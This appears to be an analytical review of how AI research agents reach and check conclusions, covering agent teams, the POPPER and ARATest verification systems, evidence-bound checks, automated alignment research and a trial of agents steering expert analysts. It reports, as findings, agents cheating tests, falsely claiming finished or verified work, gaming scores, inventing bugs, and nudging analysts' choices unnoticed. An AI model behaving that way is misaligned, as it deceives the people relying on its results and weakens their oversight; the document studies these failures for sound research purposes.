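Gao and Xiao conclude that the final estimates are more alike than the first ones but no more "correct". When first estimating volatility, 1% of agents made a separate allowance for the unusual years 2020 and 2022. After reading five example papers, 96% did, and the typical estimate fell from about 3% a year to either 0.2% or 1.2%, depending on the form of the regression. The allowance may well be sensible, but the 96% agreement shouldn't be counted as 144 separate judgements in its favour, because the agents had all read the same papers. AI reviewers had picked those papers, so the reviewers' preferences could have spread to every agent.

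Agreement among agents that never communicated can mislead too. To estimate the realized spread or the price impact, an agent must work out whether the buyer or the seller started each trade. The usual method is known to perform poorly for a fund traded as fast as SPY, but none of the 150 agents checked how well it worked. All 150 also fitted a straight-line trend, which only 35% of human teams did in an earlier study of a different market. The wording of the task may have encouraged that choice.

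The agreement on the quoted spread deserves more trust, mainly because it can be checked against the raw data, where the spread fell by 43% over the decade, consistent with the agents' estimates. Disagreement can also be useful. Gao and Xiao suggest running a set of agents before a study begins to find out whether the question is too vague. A researcher would have learned from the split over trading volume to specify dollars or shares, which voting would not have revealed.

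### Dividing the work

Teams seem most useful when their members do different things. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave six agents the research questions of three published papers but not the findings. The agents were built on models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic and worked in a system called Station, where each agent chooses its own direction, runs experiments and publishes results for the others to build on. The final reports contained 62.7% of the withheld findings on average. AI Scientist-v2 recovered 14% to 21%, depending on its model, and OpenAI's Codex Multiagent-v2, in which one agent delegates to others, recovered 15%.

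Codex Multiagent-v2 is also a team, so the comparison does not show that six agents are better than one. Part of Station's advantage came from a supervising agent that stopped the others from changing direction early, and from regular prompts to reassess their work. On one task, removing both cut the recovery rate from 76% to 58%, still far above the rival systems' rates. The single agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested also gave up on ideas too early, so this kind of supervision looks worth having.

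However, the score counts true findings and does not penalise false ones, so it is weak evidence of how well the team judged its results. Du and Chung note that the agents still spent considerable effort on directions that human researchers find unpromising. GPT-5.5 was one of the six agents, and it both wrote and graded the final reports. Still, experts who assessed reports without knowing their origin largely agreed with its grades.

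When agents share results, one agent's wrong verdict can become another's starting point. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) measures how often agents build on their own false improvements. In a model-training task called the speedrun, repeating a run changed the result more than most changes to the settings did, and agents claimed improvements several times more often than they made them. Of 324 follow-up experiments, 194 built on an improvement that was not real. The paper does not present this as a test of teams, but a shared library would pass the same false improvements on to every member.

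Two small cases, both anecdotal, show how a whole team can miss a fault. In the first, a researcher had Claude Code, running on Claude Opus 4.6, carry out an experiment and give the 400 responses to eight sub-agents, 50 to each. One sub-agent caught a bug in how a program had parsed the data, which the researcher later confirmed. But only one of the eight flagged a data fault that affected 68% of the runs. This may have been the same fault. If the affected runs were spread evenly, each sub-agent had about 34 of them in its batch.

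A majority vote would have accepted the data as sound by seven to one. For faults like this, a single warning should be enough to stop the work until someone has checked. This rule will produce more false alarms. If each sub-agent wrongly raises a warning 2% of the time, eight independent ones will produce at least one false alarm in about 15% of cases, which seems acceptable for catching a fault in two-thirds of the data. Even with this rule, eight agents that each have a one in eight chance of noticing a fault will all miss it about a third of the time.

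The second case comes from the AI Village, where models from several companies each have a computer and share a group chat. Tekofsky recounts in *Research Robots* that the models had two weeks to run a study on people and chose to ask how far people trust recommendations from an AI. They were older models, including GPT-5, o3, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their first plan had 90 experimental conditions and 126 participants. They recruited 39 people, but the survey Claude Opus 4.1 had written contained no experimental condition, so every participant had the same treatment. According to AI Digest's *Design, run and write up a human subjects experiment*, a model-written summary, the team discovered the omission only after collecting the responses, although three of the agents had tested the survey beforehand.

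The agents reached wrong conclusions along the way even though they worked as a team. o3 spent most of the two weeks recording 26 software bugs that Tekofsky considers fictional, and GPT-5 spent most of its time helping. Claude Opus 4.1 calculated statistics from the three trial responses, which the agents themselves had given, and declared the sample "biased" because all the participants were young and had declined to state their gender.

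The team handled the real data better. Gemini's final report went through the errors in the experiment, and Tekofsky does not mention the team drawing any conclusion about trust from the 39 responses. The experiment had only one condition, so the responses could not show whether anything about an AI's recommendation changes how much people trust it.

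## Rules and checks that limit a model's verdict

The regime-shift check tests an agent's explanation against a prediction instead of asking another model whether the explanation sounds right. Other systems go further by using a fixed rule to turn the outcome into a verdict, though a model still designs the tests or interprets the claim. The rule removes some of the ways the model could reach a wrong conclusion, but the verdict still depends on the tests or interpretation the model supplies.

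### Adding up evidence with e-values

*Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes POPPER, a system that tests a broad hypothesis, such as that a certain gene regulates an immune protein, by trying to refute the opposite view, that the gene has no effect. One agent designs a narrower test that can be run on existing data, and a second model discards the test if it has too little to do with the hypothesis. Another agent writes and runs the code, which produces a p-value, and a formula combines the result with those of earlier tests.

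A formula such as e = 1/(2√p) turns each p-value into an e-value, a non-negative score whose expected value is at most 1 if there is no effect. If there is no effect, a valid p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the average of 1/(2√p) over that range is 1. A score far above 1 is therefore evidence of an effect.

Suppose three tests give p-values of 0.01, 0.04 and 0.05. Their e-values are 5, 2.5 and 2.24, which POPPER multiplies to get about 28. This exceeds 20, the threshold for a 5% error rate (1/0.05), so POPPER accepts the hypothesis. The threshold works because a score that is never negative and averages at most 1 has at most a 1 in 20 chance of reaching 20.

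The agent may also keep testing until the total passes 20 and then stop. With ordinary p-values, testing until something is significant produces false positives, but here a test that finds no evidence lowers the total. A test with a p-value of 1 has an e-value of 0.5, which halves the total. If such a test had come before the other three, the total would have been 14 and the agent would have needed more evidence.

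The rule is strict because it allows this flexibility. A single test passes the threshold only if its p-value is below about 0.0006. Fisher's method, an older way of combining p-values, would give the same three tests a joint p-value of 0.0014, which is much stronger evidence than a total of 28 suggests. But it assumes that the tests are independent and that nobody uses the results to decide when to stop.

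### When the guarantee fails

The 5% guarantee requires that if the gene has no effect, the "no effect" statement in each test is also true. Each p-value must be valid given everything the agents already know, so the designing agent has to choose each test before seeing its data. POPPER enforces this by showing that agent only the names and descriptions of the data tables. The decision to stop testing may depend only on the results so far.

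Huang and colleagues print an example in which POPPER tests whether the gene ZAP70 regulates interleukin-2, an immune-signalling protein.

| Test | p-value | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| ZAP70's protein binds to others in the interleukin-2 pathway | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| ZAP70 activity correlates with that of pathway genes across tissues | 0.0088 | 2.67 |
| Variants that change ZAP70 activity also change the pathway's activity | none (test failed to run) | not given |
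| Rare variants in ZAP70 go with differences in related immune traits | 0.00047 | 30.78 |

The last total matches the formula only if the failed test counts as a p-value of 1. That is the cautious choice, because otherwise an agent could drop an unwelcome test by letting it fail.

The second test is weaker than its p-value suggests. ZAP70 and the pathway genes could be active in the same tissues simply because those tissues contain many immune cells. A correlation would then be likely even if ZAP70 regulated nothing, and the test would not follow from the hypothesis. Without this test's e-value of 5.3, the final total would be about 5.8, below the threshold of 10 set by the 10% error rate that Huang and colleagues used in their experiments. The verdict in this example therefore depends on the doubtful test.

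The POPPER paper measured how often its method accepts false hypotheses by shuffling the columns of the data so that no hypothesis was true. The model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024. The table gives the percentage of false hypotheses accepted; the target was 10%.

| Version | Six mixed fields | Interleukin-2 | Interferon-gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 10.3 | 8.2 | 8.5 |
| Without the relevance check | 13.4 | 34.0 | 30.0 |
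| Fisher's method instead of e-values | 31.1 | 26.4 | 17.3 |

Removing the relevance check more than tripled the error rate on the two gene tasks, although the formula stayed the same. Using a weaker model had a similar effect. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, the full system accepted 78% of false hypotheses about interleukin-2. The mathematical guarantee holds only when the tests are valid, and a model can supply invalid ones. Huang and colleagues found that misread p-values were the most common cause of POPPER's failures (36%), while 17% came from tests that did not follow from the hypothesis.

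Shuffling also makes the check easier to pass in one respect. Shuffled data contains no associations that a model could have learned in training, but the model may well have been trained on text about the real databases. It could then choose a test because it had already learned the result, and the p-value would not be valid given that prior information.

POPPER either accepts a hypothesis or leaves it unvalidated, so it can't distinguish "not supported" from "inconclusive". Nine biologists and statisticians who did the interleukin-2 task by hand had error rates similar to POPPER's and took almost ten times as long, but nine people are too few to establish that POPPER is as good as they are.

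### Turning a claim into a test

A verdict can also be wrong because the judge misreads what the claim covers. *From Prose to Properties* (He, Liu and Chen, October 2026) presents ARATest, which addresses this problem with a method from software testing. A model writes a declaration that specifies which numbers to compare, on which cases, in which direction and with what tolerance. Ordinary code then computes the verdict. For a claim about every case in a set, the verdict is "violated" if any case fails, "holds" if all pass, and "inconclusive" if no case fails but at least one cannot be decided.

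For example, one paper claimed that, on four named datasets, a new measure predicts image classifiers' performance on unfamiliar pictures better than their ordinary accuracy does. On a fifth dataset in the paper's table, ordinary accuracy is the far better predictor, with a correlation of 0.98 against 0.58. The claim explicitly excludes that dataset, so the result limits the claim but does not refute it. A judge that read the whole table without knowing about the exclusion could easily treat the result as a refutation.

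Another paper stated that its method trains 8.4 times faster than a rival. In its table, the rival took 5,128.3 units of time and the method took 592.1, a ratio of 8.66. Rounding cannot explain the gap, since only ratios from 8.35 to 8.45 round to 8.4. The paper's authors confirmed the error. ARATest found a similar error in a second paper, whose authors also confirmed it. A reader would have to redo the division to notice the first error, because the table does not give the ratio beside the training times.

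He and colleagues applied ARATest to 243 claims, taken mostly from machine-learning papers that an AI tool had converted into structured files. Only 54 claims received a faithful declaration with all the evidence it needed. Of these, 32 held, 8 were violated and 14 were inconclusive. Half of the inconclusive verdicts came from rounding. A paper may report a gain of 21.8 points from scores of 79.1 and 57.3, but each score could be off by up to 0.05, so the true gain could round to a different number.

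Conversion errors caused four of the eight violations. In one, the tool had swapped two column headings. A rule can be applied correctly to a faulty copy of the evidence, so someone has to check the source before blaming the paper. The low coverage is also a best case, because He and colleagues designed their rules on the same 243 claims.

They also planted 553 faults in tables from two papers. ARATest found all of them, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna found 342 when judging directly and 319 with a calculator. The comparison favours ARATest because the correct answers came from applying the declared rule exactly, which is what ARATest's code does. Its perfect score therefore mainly confirms that the code works. In 127 of its 211 misses when judging directly, GPT-6 Luna correctly rejected the claim but pointed to a different fault. With the calculator, 37 runs stopped because they exceeded an input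 limit.

When the judge, GPT-6 Luna, was given the same evidence five times, it reached the same verdict every time in only 396 of 504 cases. Code gives the same answer each time, but that doesn't help if the declaration is wrong, and only AI reviewers checked the declarations. The false-alarm rate is also uncertain. ARATest raised no false alarms in the 19 cases where the claim was true, but with so few cases, that result is compatible with a rate of up to about 18%.

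When an agent ran new experiments, the rules sometimes prevented a verdict that a person might have given. One paper described a statistical method with one temperature setting, but its released code used another. The agent found that the paper's setting lowered the method's detection rate by 4.2 percentage points (95% interval 3.0 to 5.3), so the two settings clearly differ. Under a rule fixed in advance, they would count as equivalent only if the whole interval lay within 5 points of zero. The interval extends slightly beyond that, which leaves it unclear whether the difference is small enough to ignore, so the verdict was "inconclusive". In another experiment, no rule set a limit on acceptable change, so the verdict was "inconclusive" whatever the size of the change.

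Such tests worked less well when agents ran them unattended. Of 60 scheduled runs, 7 returned complete reports. In three of the four batches that upheld a claim about the same statistical method, the agent had reused a random seed or row order already in the paper's evidence, so the new experiment partly repeated the old one.

### Checking that the work exists

A useful check before judging a result is whether the experiment ran. Chen (2025), in *Evidence-Bound Autonomous Research (EviBound)*, tested a system that accepts a claim of success only if a record supports it. Before a run, three agents must approve a list of the files and measurements that would prove success. Afterwards, a program searches the experiment log for the run, checks that it finished and looks for the listed files.

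Without these two checks, an agent told to criticise its own work claimed success on all eight tasks, but none of those claims could be verified. With both checks, seven tasks passed and the system blocked the eighth before it ran.

The first figure overstates the problem because the agent without checks did not have to log its work, so a task that it completed but never recorded would count as a false claim. Each task was also run only once, and whether an agent creates a record can change from run to run. Chen argues that one run is enough because a record either exists or does not, but this only makes the search for the record repeatable. The model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and newer models may log more reliably.

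Chen concludes that both checks are necessary because the version with only the later check had a 25% rate of false claims. But the later check had blocked the claim in both cases counted in that figure, so neither claim should have reached a report. The approval step caught the problems sooner and avoided wasted runs, but the experiment does not show that it prevented any false claims.

A record is also only a minimum requirement. An agent that trains on the wrong dataset but logs everything will pass. Many of the misattributed numbers in the papers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues traced might also pass, since most of them did exist somewhere in the agent's files.

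### Delegation with a trusted score

The dispute over how much to delegate is sharpest in alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Anthropic's 2026 studies of automated alignment researchers support delegation for problems with a trusted score. In these studies, AI agents propose methods, run experiments and use the score to decide what to try next.

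*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) gives "performance gap recovered" as an example of such a score. It applies when researchers train a strong model on a weak model's imperfect answers. Suppose the weak model is right 60% of the time, and the strong model would reach 90% if it learned from correct answers. If the strong model reaches 81% after learning from the weak model's answers, it has recovered 21 of the 30 points, or 70% of the gap. The researchers have the correct answers, so they can calculate the score without asking the agent whether its method worked.

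Ding and colleagues argue that automated discoveries are trustworthy when a separate verifier decides which ones count, as when a program checks every step of a mathematical proof. ChemCrow's developers found that GPT-4 could not reliably tell correct results from flawed ones when it evaluated its own work. Separate verifiers are rare in automated research. Of the nine systems in the survey that ran the whole research cycle on their own, only one had an externally validated check inside the cycle, and that system predates language-model agents.

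A score can still be misleading because agents sometimes game it, as they did in Anthropic's studies. Even when no agent games the score, picking the best of many methods inflates the winner's result. If 100 equally good methods have independent chance errors, the highest score will be too high by about 2.5 standard errors on average. Testing the winner on fresh data corrects this, but it cannot show whether a method that works on today's test will work on a much more capable model, which is the question alignment researchers care about most.

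### Judgements without a score

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute doubt that success on scored problems carries over to the final judgement. In the plan they examine, each generation of agents helps to judge whether the next one is safe. That judgement is an estimate of the probability that the new model is secretly pursuing a goal of its own. Researchers can't measure this directly, because letting a dangerous model act freely would be the harm the research is meant to prevent. They have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests, and then judge how much these reveal.

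Bowkis and colleagues argue that people are systematically bad at some of these judgements, and that agents trained on human approval will keep making the errors people overlook. Suppose, for illustration, that agents make 100 obvious errors, of which reviewers catch 90%, and 100 subtle ones, of which they catch 10%. Reviewers then catch 100 of the 200 errors and miss the other 100. If training removes errors in proportion to how often reviewers catch them, 10 obvious and 90 subtle errors remain. Reviewers now catch only 18 of these 100 errors and miss 82. In this example, a clean review becomes much weaker evidence that the work is sound, as Bowkis and colleagues fear, but the work itself improves. They also make the stronger suggestion that reviewed work by agents could contain more errors than similar human work. That requires further assumptions, such as agents making new kinds of subtle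 error or producing more work than reviewers can read properly.

Their other main concern is correlated evidence. They imagine ten papers that each suggest a model is safe but share an assumption that might be false. Suppose safe and dangerous models are equally likely beforehand, a safe model always passes each paper's test, and a dangerous one passes half the time. If the tests are independent, ten passes reduce the probability that the model is dangerous to about 0.1%. But if there is a 20% chance that the shared assumption is wrong, in which case every model passes every test, ten passes leave that probability at about 17%, and a thousand more such papers would barely change it. Votes from judges with correlated errors have the same weakness, as would a POPPER total built from tests with a common flaw.

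This second argument is stronger because it doesn't depend on agents being worse than people, only on a shared assumption that nobody has accounted for. There is also some evidence that models would add to the problem, since leading models from different companies often make the same errors when they judge text.

Bowkis and colleagues offer an argument and no experiment, but they cite misconduct by current models. When given impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished 29% of the time. Researchers caught these failures, so they are weak evidence for errors that escape detection. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that human research has such errors too, and that most fields correct them by trial and error. They think alignment is different because the first serious mistake could be catastrophic. This is less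 of a problem, as they say, while models are weak enough to test safely, and it becomes more serious as models become more capable.

The two positions are compatible so far, since one concerns problems that have a score and the other concerns problems that don't. They disagree about whether skill at scored problems carries over to unscored ones, or whether researchers can break an unscored question into parts that people can check. Bowkis and colleagues point out that checking each part is not enough if errors in the parts are correlated, because someone still has to combine the parts.

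Some of this could be tested now. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving agents research questions whose answers appeared after the agents' training ended, asking agents to predict groups of correlated events, and having one team hide errors in a collection of papers for another to find. An experimenter could also use mock results to test how an agent handles correlation, by giving it ten favourable reports that share one planted flaw and checking whether its confidence rises as if the reports were independent.

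### What human review adds

Human review is the usual answer to these worries, but it helps less if the reviewer's opinion comes from the agent. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which 50 professional analysts used Claude Code to assess an advice programme for a fictional farming cooperative. They made four decisions about method, each with two defensible options. A coin flip, which the analysts did not know about, determined which option the agent would favour. The agent had to argue for its option without distorting the data, and to concede if the evidence went against that option.

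The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if its advice had no effect. The same rate would result if the agent determined 72% of the choices and the analysts matched it by chance in half of the rest. Agreement was highest on how to measure productivity (92%) and lowest on which farms to include (81%), according to Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями*, a Russian-language press report.

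Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, a Romanian report, says that analysts who had stated a preference before the agent argued its case changed their choice 60% of the time when the agent disagreed and 6% when it agreed. When explaining their decisions, 77% used the agent's arguments at least once, but only 15% credited it. About half thought the final recommendation reflected their own judgement more than the agent's, but Obozrevatel adds that the agent had influenced them about as much as the others. Asking reviewers whether they made up their own minds is therefore not a reliable check.

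The effect on the final recommendation was smaller and less certain. When the agent favoured extending the programme to all farms, 54% of analysts recommended it, compared with 36% when the agent favoured the alternative. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic*, an Italian report, gives a p-value of 0.037 for this effect, or 0.069 in the main analysis, which adjusts for differences between participants. Both come from one-sided tests, which look for an effect in only one direction, and two-sided tests would roughly double them. By this stage the analysts had a numerical estimate and a threshold to compare it with, which may have left less room for persuasion. But the estimate depended on earlier choices of method, so an agent could affect the verdict by influencing those choices, without arguing for the verdict directly.

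The trial shows that an analyst who works alongside an agent is not an independent second judge of its choices. However, it covered only one task, and Anthropic had deliberately made the agents more opinionated than usual. Both options were reasonable, so following the agent was not a mistake, and the result doesn't show that analysts would accept a false claim.

Working with an agent may still improve an analysis. Mediafax reports that 3 of the 50 analysts who worked with an agent made serious methodological errors, compared with 6 of the 11 who worked without one. The difference is too large to explain by chance, but those 11 had chosen to work without an agent and were less experienced on average, so the agent may not have caused it.

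People may also be less willing to call a question unresolved once a model has offered an answer. TecnoAndroid describes five experiments by Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro in which 3,132 people answered hard questions and could always choose "I don't know". Participants chose it far less often when they saw AI suggestions, which were deliberately wrong. Their accuracy fell to about a third of what it was without the suggestions, while their confidence nearly doubled. Paying for right answers and penalising wrong ones helped only slightly. A reviewer who reads an agent's firm verdict first may also be reluctant to record "inconclusive".

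Human review added more in the study by Kirgis and colleagues, where the reviewers had worked on the questions for months without the agents. The agents' own reviewing subagents mostly returned a "weak reject" for papers that the experts rejected outright. Kirgis and colleagues think harsher internal reviews might have led the agents to change their approach instead of making small revisions. Experts with that much background will not be available for most questions. An easier safeguard is for reviewers to record a verdict under a pre-set rule before they read the agent's. Anthropic's trial suggests that many would change their verdict after reading the agent's, but the record would at least make those changes visible.
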